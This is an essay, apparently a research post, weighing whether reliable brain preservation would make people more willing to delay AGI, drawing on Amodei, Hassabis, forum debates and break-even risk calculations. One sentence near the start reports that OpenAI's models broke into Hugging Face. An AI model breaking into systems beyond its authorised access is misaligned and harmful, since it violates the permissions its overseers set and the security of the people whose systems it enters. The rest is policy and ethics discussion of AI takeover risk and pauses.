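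Amodei says he changed his mind about a pause because AI had started to speed up the building of more AI and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He did not change it because people had less to lose by dying. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn much from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

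In the launch model's terms, he now believes that safety research can progress faster. That belief can affect the best delay as much as preservation can. In the example with a 20 per cent initial risk, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years if research removes half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth. At the slower rate, the same delay would require 20 per cent protection.

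His father's death also points to a gap in the case for preservation. A cure for a disease would not revive preserved patients who had already died of it. They would have to wait until someone could repair or emulate a brain, which could take much longer than finding the cure.

Demis Hassabis also combines promises of cures with caution. In the *60 Minutes* interview in which he talked about ending disease, he said AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he also said that leading companies and countries would have to coordinate to make AI safe. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, in what he called "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history.

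Hassabis has said that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer. Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025) quotes him as wanting more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and perhaps a cure for cancer. If specialised systems like AlphaFold can produce many of the cures, slowing the race to AGI need not mean abandoning the sick. Most people would find that a more attractive answer to Andreessen than preservation, because patients would not have to die first.

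### Money, rivals and status

Zeleznikow-Johnston concedes that the heads of AI companies are probably not racing out of fear of death, and death rates support him. In the discussion under Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties at 0.25 per cent. Middle-aged executives face a higher rate, but even if it were 1 per cent, a selfish executive should accept a year's delay that lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

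Another participant, Knight Lee, wrote that the selfish argument for wanting superintelligence before you die of old age used to be good, but had become much weaker because people now expected superintelligence so soon. A healthy 45-year-old who expects it in three years will very probably still be alive if it takes six.

Even if preservation worked perfectly, people would still have other reasons to race to AGI. George Adams, in the same thread, argued that many people, typically men, will risk death to gain status, and that the creators of AGI will keep gaining status until it goes wrong. Lee thought that some people in the race accept that AI is dangerous but believe things will go better if their own country builds it first. Amodei similarly argues that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes humanity's passage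 through this period as "both turbulent and inevitable", and someone who believes that may see little point in holding back alone.

As a small first step towards a slower pace, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks development has to stop, quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He found it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Amodei wants companies to slow down together so that none loses its commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead. A company that waited much longer on its own would risk both, and preservation would not reduce either risk.

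Zeleznikow-Johnston's fallback argument is that "people are dying" is a persuasive public argument, whatever the speaker's real motive. Andreessen does use it that way. But Amodei and Hassabis, who say far more about cures, now call for coordination and describe competition as the obstacle. Answering that argument would take a justification away from some opponents of a slowdown, but Amodei and Hassabis would still have to worry about rivals.

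### People who do cite death

Some people outside the companies do want AI quickly because they or their families are ageing. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who had spent time in longevity circles reported that people there were very excited about AI curing ageing and dismissed concerns about safety. The contributor thought progress against ageing would make them less hostile to slowing AI. Zeleznikow-Johnston makes the same argument about preservation. This is one person's impression of an unusual group, so it is weak evidence about voters.

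In quantifying the selfish case, a LessWrong commenter estimated that delaying AGI for 20 years would kill 32 per cent of the people now alive, and would accept the delay only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 32 percentage points. At today's death rate, the share who died would be nearer 15 per cent. Either way, reliable preservation should lead someone who reasons this way to accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk. If it saved half of the people who died, the commenter's threshold would fall from 32 points to 16.

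But the same commenter seemed to count working cryonics, proven by the revival of laboratory mammals, among the things AGI could soon provide. Someone who thinks preservation needs AGI to become reliable can treat it as another reason to hurry. To persuade such a person to wait, researchers would have to make preservation credible before AGI arrives.

### What preservation could settle

The most detailed argument about preservation and the pace of AI took place under Katja Grace's post. She argued that people who want to go fast and people who want to be careful mostly hope for the same things, a great future and not dying. Winning the fight over AI policy does the winners no good if they are wrong about the danger, just as escaping from its owner does a dog no good if it runs into traffic.

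Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, replied that the two sides also have different values. He asked, among other things, how bad it would be if slower AI progress delayed medicines that would have saved our ageing parents and billions of other people.

A participant called Jono offered cryonics as an answer for people who would die before AGI arrived. Jono added that anyone who thought the odds too low could work on improving them before turning to "other, potentially catastrophic solutions". Barnett replied that cryonics could not reach everyone or spare people old age, so he wanted faster AI as well.

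Greenblatt favoured caution but did not think cryonics made much difference to the overall judgement. He and Barnett disagreed mainly about what a pause would achieve.

Barnett put the chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within 30 years at about 4 per cent. He doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it meaningfully, because he thinks safety research depends on using AI in the real world and learning from the results. Greenblatt considered a different kind of pause, which would begin once AI systems could do all the safety research themselves. It would hold back only their general capability, so that people could keep using and studying them. He thought two years of this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or perhaps a third, and that five years could easily halve it.

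A simple calculation shows where preservation would matter in this dispute. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. (The launch model uses 2.5 per cent because it turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk.) Suppose a successful launch would save everyone still alive, and count each existing person equally. A pause then saves more people than it loses if the initial risk is above these levels:

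| Length of pause | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even risk without preservation | Break-even risk with 25% protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | A half | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Two years | A third | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Five years | A half | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| One year | A tenth | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| One year | A hundredth | 43% | 36% |

Protecting a quarter of the people who die lowers each break-even risk by between a sixth and a quarter. Beliefs about how much a pause would help matter more, moving the break-even risk from 3 per cent to 43 per cent. If the risk is 4 per cent, as Barnett estimates, preservation would change whether a pause saves lives on balance only for a two-year pause that removed a third of the risk. Even then, it would have to protect people on a scale that nobody has come close to. If it saved only 2.5 per cent of the dying, the break-even risk would be 4.3 per cent and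 the pause would still lose more lives than it saved.

Some participants also weighed deaths during a delay differently. Greenblatt guessed that by common-sense morality, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Barnett thought the figure was closer to 1 percentage point. Oliver Habryka would set it lower than either. He doubted that any government facing the choice directly would accept even a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and guessed that society would tolerate closer to 0.01 per cent. If deaths are the only harm from delay, preservation would have to save 90 per cent of the dying to bring Barnett's figure down to Greenblatt's.

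Barnett defended his figure by pointing to how people behave. Societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up large debts and have fewer children, so they seem to care mostly about people alive now. Greenblatt answered that they spend even less on defeating ageing, which suggests that deaths in old age don't trouble them much. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine slows the damage of ageing, even though it isn't called anti-ageing treatment, and that people would pay large sums for treatments proven to work. Greenblatt partly accepted this.

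The same defence applies to preservation. Few people buy it, as we would expect for an expensive procedure that nobody has shown to work. We therefore can't infer from low sign-up rates how much people would value a dependable version, or how far it would change their views on AI.

Greenblatt also suspected that ordinary people are much more cautious than Bostrom's simplest calculation implies. He guessed that even if waiting could not make AI any safer, a common-sense view that counted only existing people would favour putting it off indefinitely once expected deaths reached somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent of humanity. The corresponding limit in Bostrom's now-or-never example is 97 per cent. If Greenblatt is right, most people who think AI is dangerous already want to wait, so preservation would change few of their minds.

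Better preservation would not spare anyone the years of decline that Barnett wants to prevent, or settle whether the loss of humanity would be a disaster if AI systems carried on in our place. Barnett says his concern for the distant future does not particularly favour humans over AIs, and another participant regarded intelligent machines as our descendants. People who would welcome such successors have a reason to build them that doesn't depend on fear of death.

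David Patterson raised the problem of consent. He imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that had a 10 per cent chance of killing her and a 50 per cent chance of letting her live to 200. On average the injection would lengthen her life, but almost any parent would be furious. Launching a dangerous AI imposes a similar gamble on everyone. Preservation is also a gamble, but people who choose it don't force it on anyone else. That gives people who want a longer life a reason to prefer it, even at worse odds.

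### People who have already signed up

If protection makes people more patient, those who have arranged their own preservation should be more willing than others to wait for AGI. The best-known people who have done so hold different views. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Max More, a former chief executive of Alcor, has argued against pausing AI. Robin Hanson is less alarmed than Yudkowsky about machines with strange values, and has pointed out that our biological descendants would also come to differ from us.

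The case of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems more direct, but it is weak evidence about whether protection changes minds. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that he was one of 25 people who had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join Nectome's waiting list. He told the magazine he assumed his brain would be uploaded one day. He has since led one of the companies at the front of the race. However, a place on the list gave him no protection, because Nectome had no service to offer, and nobody knows whether he would have moved even faster if he hadn't joined.

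Even people with a full contract may have little confidence in it. At Hanson's 5 per cent chance of revival, a contract lengthens the best delay in the 20 per cent example by only about five months. That difference would be too small to notice in a person's public statements about AI.

The few thousand people who have signed up are also unusual in ways that affect their views on AI. Many are optimistic about technology in general, which could make them keen on both preservation and AGI. Others discovered both cryonics and warnings about AI through Yudkowsky's writing. LessWrong has surveyed its readers about both subjects, so someone could compare the answers, but a positive or negative correlation might only reflect where people picked up their ideas. Asking the same people about AI before and after they sign up would be more informative.

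Jono argued that if accelerationists really wanted to avoid death, nearly all of them would be investing in cryonics, so those who have not signed up can't be looking carefully at where they are heading. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that delay will kill them, but there are other explanations for not signing up. *Hope and False Hope* lists reasons why people may refuse to consider cryonics, including lack of money, fear of what others will think, suspicion that it is a scam, and doubt that anyone could ever rebuild a person from frozen tissue. An accelerationist who thinks revival is nearly impossible is being consistent in relying on AI to cure ageing before they die.

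Another reason not to sign up for cryonics is doubt that humanity will last long enough for revival. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to be preserved, so some of those most worried about AI will never sign up. Cryonics customers might therefore seem relaxed about AI even if preservation had not changed anyone's mind.

### Whether signing up encourages haste

In an older exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that cryonics gives people a selfish reason to care about the future and help prevent extinction. Another objected that it also gives them a reason to hurry superintelligence so that it arrives before they die. Several people replied that this was backwards, since people lose less by waiting if they can be preserved. The objector conceded that the claim did not make sense and asked people to stop replying to it.

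The objector was right to withdraw it, but signing up doesn't remove a person's interest in an early launch. Unless preservation is certain to work, a customer would still rather be alive when the cures arrive. Signing up also gives a personal stake in AGI to people who had expected to die long before it, because they may need superintelligence to revive them. Another participant thought this would increase support for research towards superintelligence. The new customers might be content to wait for it, but any money they gave to AI research could bring the launch closer.

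The best AGI launch date for people already in storage depends on how safe the storage is, because storage failure affects them as death affects the living. In the 20 per cent example, someone whose storage never fails gains from every further year of safety research and loses nothing by waiting. If 1 per cent of the people in storage are lost each year, the best launch date for them is about eight years away, when the risk has fallen to 8.7 per cent. If more than about 2.6 per cent are lost each year, an immediate launch is best for them. The records of Alcor and the Cryonics Institute are too short to rule out a failure rate that high.

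Some living customers can't safely wait either. Unless the law allows early preservation, a customer with Alzheimer's disease has nearly as much reason to want a quick cure as someone with no contract, because the illness destroys what the provider is supposed to save.

The objector on LessWrong still had a different worry, about the people cryonics might draw into AI research. To convince anyone that revival is possible, advocates have to explain superintelligence, and they do so by appealing to the listener's wish to survive. The objector feared that this would attract researchers motivated mainly by self-interest, whom governments or business leaders could more easily threaten or control. The objector had no evidence that this had happened. The concern is also weaker now that AI companies publicly promise cures for disease, because most potential researchers reached by a preservation campaign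 would already have heard that AI might save their lives.
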